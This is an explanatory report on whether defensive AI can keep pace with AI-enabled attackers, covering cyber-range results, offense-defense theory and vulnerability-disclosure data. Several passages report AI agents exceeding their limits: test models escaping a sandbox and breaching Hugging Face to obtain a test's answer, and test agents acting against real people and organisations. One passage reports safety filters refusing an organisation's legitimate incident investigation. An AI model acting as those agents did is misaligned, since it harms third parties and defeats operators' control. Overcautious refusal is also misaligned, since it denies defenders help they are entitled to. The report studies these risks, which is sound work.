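# Whether AI Systems Can Defend Against Other AI Systems, and What the Answer Means for International Governance

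## What does it mean for one AI system to defend against another?

Defensive AI means AI systems that people use to prevent, detect, block or repair harm caused by other people using AI or by AI systems themselves. Simple versions are already in use. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives the example of banks, whose models learn what normal payments look like and flag suspicious ones within milliseconds. People disagree about how far this approach can go. Some people hold that good AI systems will stop bad ones. Others answer that a defender has to succeed every time, and that some kinds of attack may need to succeed only once.

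Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the optimistic view to the journalist Billy Perrigo as "my good AI against your bad AI" and compared the good systems to police and armies.

Much policy depends on who is right. If defense works, dangerous AI systems can exist without catastrophe, even if criminals have them, and governments can put most of their effort into helping defenders. Some people would go further and pursue defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means developing protective technologies faster than those attackers can use. If defense fails, somebody has to stop dangerous systems from being built or from spreading. Stopping their spread requires nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from those who do not yet have it. Rival states would also need verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.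 Both are much harder to arrange than software fixes. Nouri doubts that they would be enough, because export controls and company safeguards cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy, and proposes defensive AI as a third pillar of American policy alongside them.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that takes actions toward a goal with little human help. In computer security, agents work on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can use. Finding vulnerabilities used to require skills that few people had. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, now do it well. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability because, with the right tools and access, the model can find security flaws that nobody knew about.

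The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures such skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to test attackers or defenders. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through the hardest one in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

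Zero Energy, as AISI named the range, took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defense agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. One run by the newer model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

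AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. Those safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. Later tests found a narrower gap, though AISI cautioned that these tests do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps at the frontier. Such a lag can give defenders a head start, which is the time between defenders getting an AI capability and attackers getting an equivalent one.

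### Who attacks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious use of AI from malfunctions, including loss of control. This section likewise separates misuse from rogue AI. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, whether they are private criminals, terrorists or people working for a state. A rogue AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not choose and resists or escapes their control.

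AI helps criminals mostly by lowering their costs. In late November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers took software written for security testers and ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This fits the assessment in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but very likely to raise their speed, scale and efficiency. Their aims still matter for defense, because a gang that lives on ransoms has some reason to leave its victims able to operate, while a terrorist group may have none.

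States have money, specialists and patience. They also have territory and interests to lose, so other states can deter them or bargain with them. An article in Lawfare argues that cyber conflict between states is likely to become tamer when they use AI for both attack and defense. But it adds that as attacks get harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike and risk unintended escalation.

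The evidence on rogue AI is newer and harder to classify. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Five days after the company made this public, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). It reports that the models used a zero-day (a vulnerability that attackers are using before the software's maker has a fix) to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solution. AISI had a similar incident that month, when its test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge.

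These cases count only partly as rogue AI. OpenAI's models escaped their enclosure and did something their operators had not chosen. They were plainly not aligned, meaning that they did not reliably do what the people responsible for them intended. But they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, though by means it had not foreseen, and Axios mentions no attempt to resist shutdown. A system that hid or copied itself to protect lasting aims of its own would be much harder to defend against.

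The kind of attacker matters a great deal for law and diplomacy, since police can arrest a criminal and a state can sign a treaty, but neither option works against a rogue AI. It matters less in the first hours of an attack. Hugging Face, for example, removed its intruder before learning that no human enemy had sent it.

### What defenders have to do

Defense consists of four tasks: to prevent an attack, to detect it, to stop it and to recover from it.

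Prevention removes the opportunity for an attack, most often by fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, cited that figure as a sign of how AI speeds up both finding and fixing flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

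The Hugging Face case is a good example of detection. The company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records. Correlating those signals exposed the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Stopping an attack means cutting the attacker off before the harm grows. When AISI's own test agents misbehaved, it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That is fast for a human organisation, but software can take many actions in an hour, which is one reason AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists automated response among the main uses of AI for defenders.

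Recovery means restoring what the attacker damaged. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and learn what the intruder had touched. This took hours, when it would usually take days.

An attacker who gets past prevention may still fail later. The intruder at Hugging Face needed a weekend to move from one compromised machine into several internal clusters, and every step left traces. Whether one success is enough for an attacker therefore depends on when the harm occurs. Defenders have several chances to stop an attack that does harm only after a long series of actions, but they must rely almost entirely on prevention when the first success does irreversible damage.

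### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offense-defense balance is what an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it, in one particular kind of conflict. It can be written as a ratio:

balance = attacker's cost of success ÷ defender's cost of prevention

A higher ratio of attack cost to defense cost is better for the defender. Suppose breaking into a hospital's network costs $1,000 and securing the network against that attack costs $50,000, a ratio of 1 to 50. AI then cuts the cost of the attack to $100 and the cost of securing the network to $1,000. The ratio is now 1 to 10, so the balance has moved toward defense. But the attack is also ten times cheaper, so many more people can afford it, and a hospital that has not spent the $1,000 on security is worse off than before.

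Real figures are rarely available for both halves of the ratio. The $168 from Zero Energy is for the attacker's half, not what it would have cost to keep the model out. A ratio measured in software also does not apply to biology, where both the weapons and the defenses are different.

Scholars and officials disagree about whether AI favors attack or defense, even within computer security. *Deception and Detection*, a paper in the journal *International Security*, argues that it favors defense, because cyberattacks depend on creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defense depends on recognizing patterns, which they do very well. The paper predates the Zero Energy results, and models that devise their own tools and experiments make its claim about attacks harder to sustain. They don't refute it, because building a tool is a different skill from deceiving an alert defender.

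Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the outcome as open. It argues that the advantage will vary from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it.

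### What "keeping pace" can mean

People who say that defense will keep pace with attack may mean any of three things. They may mean equal capability, where the best AI available to defenders is as good as the best available to attackers. They may mean equal deployment, where defenders are running that AI, with the permissions it needs, in the places that attackers hit. Or they may mean bounded damage, where some attacks succeed but the total harm stays at a level society can absorb.

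During the emergency at Hugging Face, commercial providers had strong defensive models, but the company could not use them when it needed them. It first gave its attack records to these frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Other organisations may have no such model in place. Looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

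Damage can stay low even where deployment lags. Hugging Face had trouble with the filters, but it found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it saw no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. But low damage is weak evidence of good defense, because attackers may be slow to adopt a new tool. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, but two months later the NCSC announced a marked rise.

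Defenders can also equal attackers in both capability and deployment and still face intolerable damage. Suppose that defensive AI blocks 99.9% of attempts, and that attackers, whose costs have fallen, make 10,000 of them. About ten will succeed. A bank can absorb ten frauds, but ten releases of an engineered virus could each start a pandemic. LeCun promised Perrigo that "smarter, good AIs" would take down the bad ones, which is a claim about capability. People who fear a single successful attack can fully accept this claim and still expect a catastrophe, because they are concerned with how much damage that attack would do.

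## What decides whether attack or defense gains more?

AI is making both attackers and defenders more capable, so a ratio of their costs measured today may be wrong next year. Whether the ratio shifts toward attack or defense depends on the kind of conflict. The theory that explains why was first developed to study armies and borders.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because even a state that doesn't want conquest then has a reason to strike first. "Easier" could refer to how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending, or to how much it gains by moving first. Twenty years later Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the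 balance by spending alone and treated the gain from moving first separately. Their balance is essentially the attacker-to-defender cost ratio already described, applied to taking territory.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio of attack spending to defense spending at which an attack just succeeds can change as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, overcoming $2 million of defense may cost more or less than $6 million. Suppose a state can afford a wall along only half its border, so invaders walk around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invaders are much worse off. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of cost, and the German army attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible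 that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

They call this effect scaling, meaning how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their model of an invasion, equal growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. The front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. When each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any point.

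### One hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender finds a share *d* and fixes every one it finds. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with this many usable flaws, on average:

flaws only the attacker has = N × a × (1 − d)

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not data. A program has 100 flaws, and both sides find the same share of them.

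| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has (average) | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them. If that share is 10%, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has usually found only one of those ten, so the defender's work hardly matters. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made this argument about real software in 2005. Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, so better tools reduce the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about.

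The last column of the table shows that if a single flaw is enough for the attacker, the defender gains almost nothing until both sides find nearly every flaw. Even when both find 99% of them, the attacker still has better than even odds. If the attacker needs a large collection of flaws, the defender starts gaining once both sides find half. People who disagree about whether AI favors defense in software may be assuming different numbers of flaws that an attacker needs.

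Unequal effort between attacker and defender changes the outcome a great deal. If a system has 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 90% of them against a defender who finds 50% has 45 to use. With the shares reversed, the attacker has 5. Once the defender finds 99%, the attacker's skill makes little difference, since even an attacker who finds every flaw has only one left to use. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how many flaws the defender misses, and many defenders barely search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations that lag in security, objects that the scaling result assumes companies invest in defense, and that an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

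The formula also leaves out the new flaws that updates add. Suppose an update adds 20 flaws, and each side has found 99% of the old flaws but only half of the new ones. The old code gives the attacker about one usable flaw, and the new code gives five. This matters because AI now writes a large share of new software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but adds that it may also help people design products with fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism depends on automated tools letting defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, which would decisively favor defense.

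The defender benefits at every level of effort when both sides use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where each finds exactly the same 50, the attacker finds none that the defender misses, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, and for that reason they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. An attacker who has an unusual tool or gets a better model first can still find flaws that the defender misses.

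Only counts of real flaws and fixes, not the formula, can show which side of the peak today's software is on.

### Why the pattern does not hold everywhere

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern of attack gaining first and defense later:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
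- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with poor cover.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any of them.

Software flaws meet all four in the idealized model, because the number of flaws is finite and a fixed flaw is useless to an attacker, but missile defense probably does not. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile out of ten gets through, so an attack with a thousand missiles lands a hundred. To stop them all, the defender would have to fire so many interceptors into the air around the ship that they would start to get in each other's way. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

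The condition to check in any new case is full coverage. A single program has a finite number of flaws, but it is much less clear that the ways to deceive an employee or alter a virus are finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe left deception and pathogens for later work, so citing their result as support for defensive AI in general goes beyond what they showed.

### When both sides keep improving

Their model is also limited to a single round, in which both sides invest once and then compare what they found. They acknowledged this limit and suspected that several rounds would give much the same result, but had not explored this in depth. Real defenders need time to find a flaw and more time to fix it, and attackers can exploit it in the meantime.

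*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models those delays and reaches a more worrying conclusion. In its baseline case, attackers grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' rate, and the expected number of exploits over all time is 34. When AI capability doubles on both sides, discovery rises to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, but the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55. (The net rate is growth minus losses, so it can more than double if growth doubles and losses don't.) Attackers then outpace discovery, and the expected number of exploits has no upper limit.

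Making patching six times faster did not help in this example, because the slower of the two defensive steps determines the outcome. Judging defensive AI by its best achievement can therefore be misleading. A tool that finds flaws quickly will not protect a company that takes months to install the fixes, and instant patching does not help against flaws that defenders have not found.

Equal growth does not always have this effect. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats each flaw as a race between an attacker and a defender, either of whom may find it at any moment. The attacker's chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of both speeds. Equal speeds give the attacker a 50% chance, and a defender nine times as fast cuts that to 10%. Doubling both speeds leaves the attacker's chance unchanged. In this model, the defender first chooses how much to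 invest in search and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. A flaw may therefore be exploitable but not worth the effort, because the defender will probably find it first or repair the damage soon afterward.

The most ambitious of these models, in chapter 6 of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), assumes that the attacker's capability grows over time. In the model, the defender has to keep funding and improving detection, whereas preventive measures, such as revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool, remain effective.

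With *a* for the attacker's capability and *P* for the prevention built up so far, they write:

growth of a = a × (μe^(−θP) − δ)

growth of P = π − ξa

In the first line, attacker capability grows at a rate μ and decays at a rate δ. Prevention slows this growth by leaving less to attack, and θ sets how strongly. In the second line, the defender adds prevention at a rate π, but each unit of attacker capability opens new weak points at a rate ξ. The rate of catastrophic, irreversible attacks rises with *a* and falls as *P* grows.

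These equations have a tipping point. With the illustrative values that Nagaraj and Lee chose, it lies at a capability of 0.60 and a prevention level of 1.61. If a contest starts with a weak attacker and plenty of prevention, the danger falls toward zero. If it starts with a strong attacker and little prevention, new weak points open faster than the defender can close them, and the danger grows without limit. Two countries with similar defenses could therefore end up in very different positions if they start on opposite sides of the boundary between these outcomes.

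In Nagaraj and Lee's example, it costs 5 units for detection to keep pace with an attacker who is not improving. The cost rises to 8 if the attacker improves at a rate of 0.0375 per period and to 50 at a rate of 0.09, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches the discount rate of 0.1. Deleting the dangerous opportunity would cost 2 units whatever the attacker does. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that faster AI progress makes prevention more important, though they stress that the two measures do different things: detection limits reversible harm, while deletion prevents irreversible harm.

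According to the paper, its numbers are illustrative and nobody has yet estimated the real ones. Its model has a single attacker and no element of chance, and neither side changes its strategy during the contest. More importantly for the debate over defensive AI, the cost of a unit of detection never falls, and the defender's own AI capability does not evolve separately. If AI made detection cheaper at the same rate as the attacker improved, the total cost of detection would stay at 5. The result about runaway detection costs therefore assumes that the improvement optimists expect will not happen.

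The argument about irreversible harm is stronger, because detection comes too late to prevent such harm. But an opportunity for harm can be removed only where somebody controls it. A bank can take away an AI agent's power to move money, but nobody can remove people's susceptibility to a new virus. Where an opportunity can't be removed entirely, defenders have to rebuild prevention as new weak points appear, and its cost advantage over detection no longer grows without limit.

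### More than one balance

In all these models, the roles of attacker and defender are fixed in advance. Between states, it is often unclear who is attacking and who is defending, and a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that speaking of "the" offense-defense balance at all is a mistake.

The essay imagines two rivals, Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so when Countryland attacks, it must spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defense. The balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so when Nationplace attacks it spends $1 for every $6 that Countryland needs to defend itself. That balance is 1:6 and favors the attacker. Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls the compound balance:

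3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The combined figure of 1:2 favors attack for both countries, even though Countryland's attacks are expensive. For every dollar Nationplace spends, Countryland must spend $3 to attack or $6 to defend, so attacking is the less expensive option. Nationplace has the advantage in both roles, but its advantage is larger when it attacks (six to one) than when it defends (three to one).

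A compound figure like this shows whether incentives favor attack or defense, but it does not predict war. A state may prefer an expensive defense to the risks of starting a war, and according to the essay, the final choice depends on strategy and context. The figure also matters only where both parties could attack. A hospital cannot strike a ransomware gang first, so the single ratio is enough for criminals. Both directions of attack matter for rival states, and perhaps for a rogue AI that people might want to shut down before it acts.

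A defense that helps a country in one conflict may also weaken its position in another. In the essay, Countryland builds a wall that raises the compound balance with Nationplace to 3:1. The wall also keeps diseases from spreading back out of Countryland, so a third country with biological weapons no longer fears infecting itself, and the balance with that country falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of the two is about 1:4, worse than Countryland's original 1:2. Averaging is a doubtful way to combine them, by the essay's own account, and a government would probably care more about the 1:50 than about any average. Defenses can also alarm rivals who fear what a protected state might do next.

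Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor attack in one domain and defense in another. They trace the difference to six factors: what the system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. Developers and governments decide most of these, which is a reason to doubt any forecast of the balance between attack and defense based on the technology alone.

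### Has the balance ever changed much?

Some skeptics think this theory predicts upheavals that history does not show. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world, nor has computer security ended hacking. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to bombers. One suggested explanation is that every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold what it takes and a hacker has to avoid getting hacked, so a tool that makes attack easier also leaves the attacker more exposed.

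Level war deaths are a fair challenge to the assumption that a powerful technology must upset the balance between attack and defense, but deaths can stay level even when the balance moves a long way. The balance is a ratio of costs, while deaths depend on how often leaders choose to fight, how large their armies are and how long the fighting lasts. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and less costly. Both states fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because keeping the peace then takes heavy armament and any war is large.

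The balance between attack and defense did shift in some well-known cases. Cannons ended the protection castles had given, and machine guns and barbed wire shifted ground warfare in Europe strongly toward defense before 1914. Historians often blame the slaughter that followed on the generals' failure to see that shift. These changes hardly show up in a six-century chart of deaths, which suggests the chart is too coarse to detect them.

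Fraud losses may also stay level only because defenders spend more each year. In that case, defense has become harder even though the damage has not grown, and a company that failed to keep up would see its losses rise.

The explanation that every attacker must also defend fits states best, and it applies least well to the attackers who cause the most concern. A state that attacks has cities and networks to protect. A lone terrorist has very little to protect, and a rogue AI that could copy itself might have less. When attacks take fewer resources, these attackers gain without becoming much more vulnerable themselves. The historical record therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will soon let one great power overwhelm another, but much weaker reason to think that small groups will stay as limited as they have been.

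### What to look for in a particular case

Five variables do most of the work in these models and disputes, and they can point in different directions within a single conflict.

The number of targets matters because a defender usually has to protect all of them. Corsi and colleagues note that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything that might have one. This disadvantage is smaller in software, where a company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines. But the owners still have to install the fix, and some never will.

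AI agents work by trying something, checking the result and trying again, so they do best when success is easy to check. An intruder knows immediately whether a stolen password works. A defender can confirm that a patch blocks a known attack, but can't confirm that every flaw is gone, except in the few programs with a mathematical proof of correctness. In other fields, the attacker may have the harder job. For example, someone designing a virus to spread between people would have to release it to be sure that it does.

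A flaw stays useful to attackers until defenders fix it. The delay depends on every step from finding the flaw to running the fix on all affected systems, and AI has to speed up the slowest step to change the outcome.

Errors can hurt defenders more than attackers. A patch that crashes a hospital's computers can do as much harm as an attack, so a careful defender tests it first and loses time. An attacker can often fail with little consequence, and AI makes it easy to try thousands of times. If attempts increase tenfold, the defender must make each one a tenth as likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins the same. However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that more attempts also give defenders more chances to discover an attack, trace it to its source, and disrupt the attacker's equipment. This helps against a gang that has to rebuild its servers,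 but it would do little to deter someone who needs to succeed only once and does not care what happens afterward.

Finally, the more damage a single success would do, the more reliable the defense has to be. Blocking 99.9% of attempts may be enough against fraud. But if one success would be a catastrophe, attackers make 1,000 independent attempts a year, and society will accept at most a 1% chance of a success each year, then each attempt can have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

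## Does AI fix software flaws faster than attackers use them?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools help the defender only once both sides find most of the flaws in a program. Flaw counts from 2026 give some evidence of how close real software is to that point. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Large software companies have so far kept up with the flaws they disclose, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have a growing backlog of flaws to fix. There is much less evidence on how quickly users install the fixes.

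### From flaw to installed patch

A flaw enters software when someone writes faulty code, and it may go unnoticed for years. If an attacker finds it first, the maker may learn of it only from the damage. If the maker's own staff find it, they can start on a fix. An outside researcher who finds it normally reports it to the maker privately. By convention, the researcher then waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, then writes, tests and releases a patch. A public record usually appears at the same time, numbered under the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Users then have to install the patch.

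| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Writing code and checking it before release | Reviewing what the AI wrote |
| Found | Searching whole programs and proving that an attack works | Very little |
| Reported | Writing the report | Judging whether the flaw matters and whether someone has already reported it |
| Fixed | Drafting and testing a patch | Accepting the patch and releasing it |
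| Installed | Testing the patch on unusual equipment | Approving the change and taking systems offline |

Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, because the record and the patch show them where to look. They can then try to exploit it before users update.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The seven finalists' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower shares for the final, 77% and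 61%, because it uses a count of 70 planted flaws that the organizers later corrected. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost about $152.

The flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) reran the contest's problems and found that fuzzing alone, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63. Most of the gap between the teams came from reliability, since several systems broke down partway through. Two of the seven teams also submitted many bad patches, with fewer than a third of their attempts correct. Bad patches lose points in a contest, and in a real project somebody has to read and reject each one.

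Since then the finalists have moved from planted flaws to real ones. By March 2026 they had found 83 real flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their human teams were sufficient, and others wanted the help but could not get permission.

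### Project Glasswing

A month later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a larger effort, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. The public could not use the model. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic and eleven other large American organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations followed in June. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

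Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used this exclusion to estimate what access was worth. The study compares the twelve partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, and asks whether the flaws they disclosed grew at different rates once the first group had the model. The regression is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

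N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more flaws than a small router maker. The month effect removes anything that changed for every firm at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. β is the extra growth in disclosed flaws that came with access. The method assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate for firms with and without access.

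Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The model found hard cases as well as easy ones. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors that are easy to confirm because they crash the program. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, so the increase was not just a backlog of old reports.

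The evidence that disclosures rose is solid. A test using a made-up launch date a year earlier shows no effect, and dropping any single firm changes little. The size of the increase is less certain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel, it is only about 40%, although that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access afterward. When Mosk allows for the possible effect of Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model from February that Chinese firms also could not use, the increase due to Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. It is safer to conclude that strong models greatly increased disclosures than that this one model doubled them.

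Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the study measures the benefit of having a better model rather than the benefit of having AI at all. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 21.4 on a test of building working attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, according to records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and tracks how long each fix takes. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users still shipped fixes for these firms' flaws in a median of one day. But both measures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed, so they would miss even a long backlog inside these companies. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies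 only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

Glasswing firms' access to Mythos Preview also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Software makers pay these researchers through bug bounties, and the researchers did not have the model themselves. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop working. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies without the model. The change per person was small, though. The most exposed researchers reported about one fewer flaw in Glasswing firms' code every two years, and part of the decline may have started before the launch.

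The study has four main limits:

- Anthropic chose the participants, which are among the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world, so other companies may not do as well with the same model.
- Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. They must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and they face restrictions on sharing details abroad. Mosk found no sign that these practices changed around the launch, but no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.
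- The data show disclosed flaws, not all flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on the share that defenders have found, and nobody can calculate that share without knowing the total.
- The data do not show whether users installed the patches.

### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' software within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which Mosk counts as flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, fell by about 70%.

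The number of flaws that attackers used did not change, although these figures seem to show defenders getting ahead. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures rise by 120%, to about 830 a month, and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%. Mosk calls this dilution. It is almost automatic, because the flaws that companies find by scanning their code are usually ones that nobody was using.

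Even the fall in the share is uncertain. It is statistically clear over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with large firms elsewhere. Mosk describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established."

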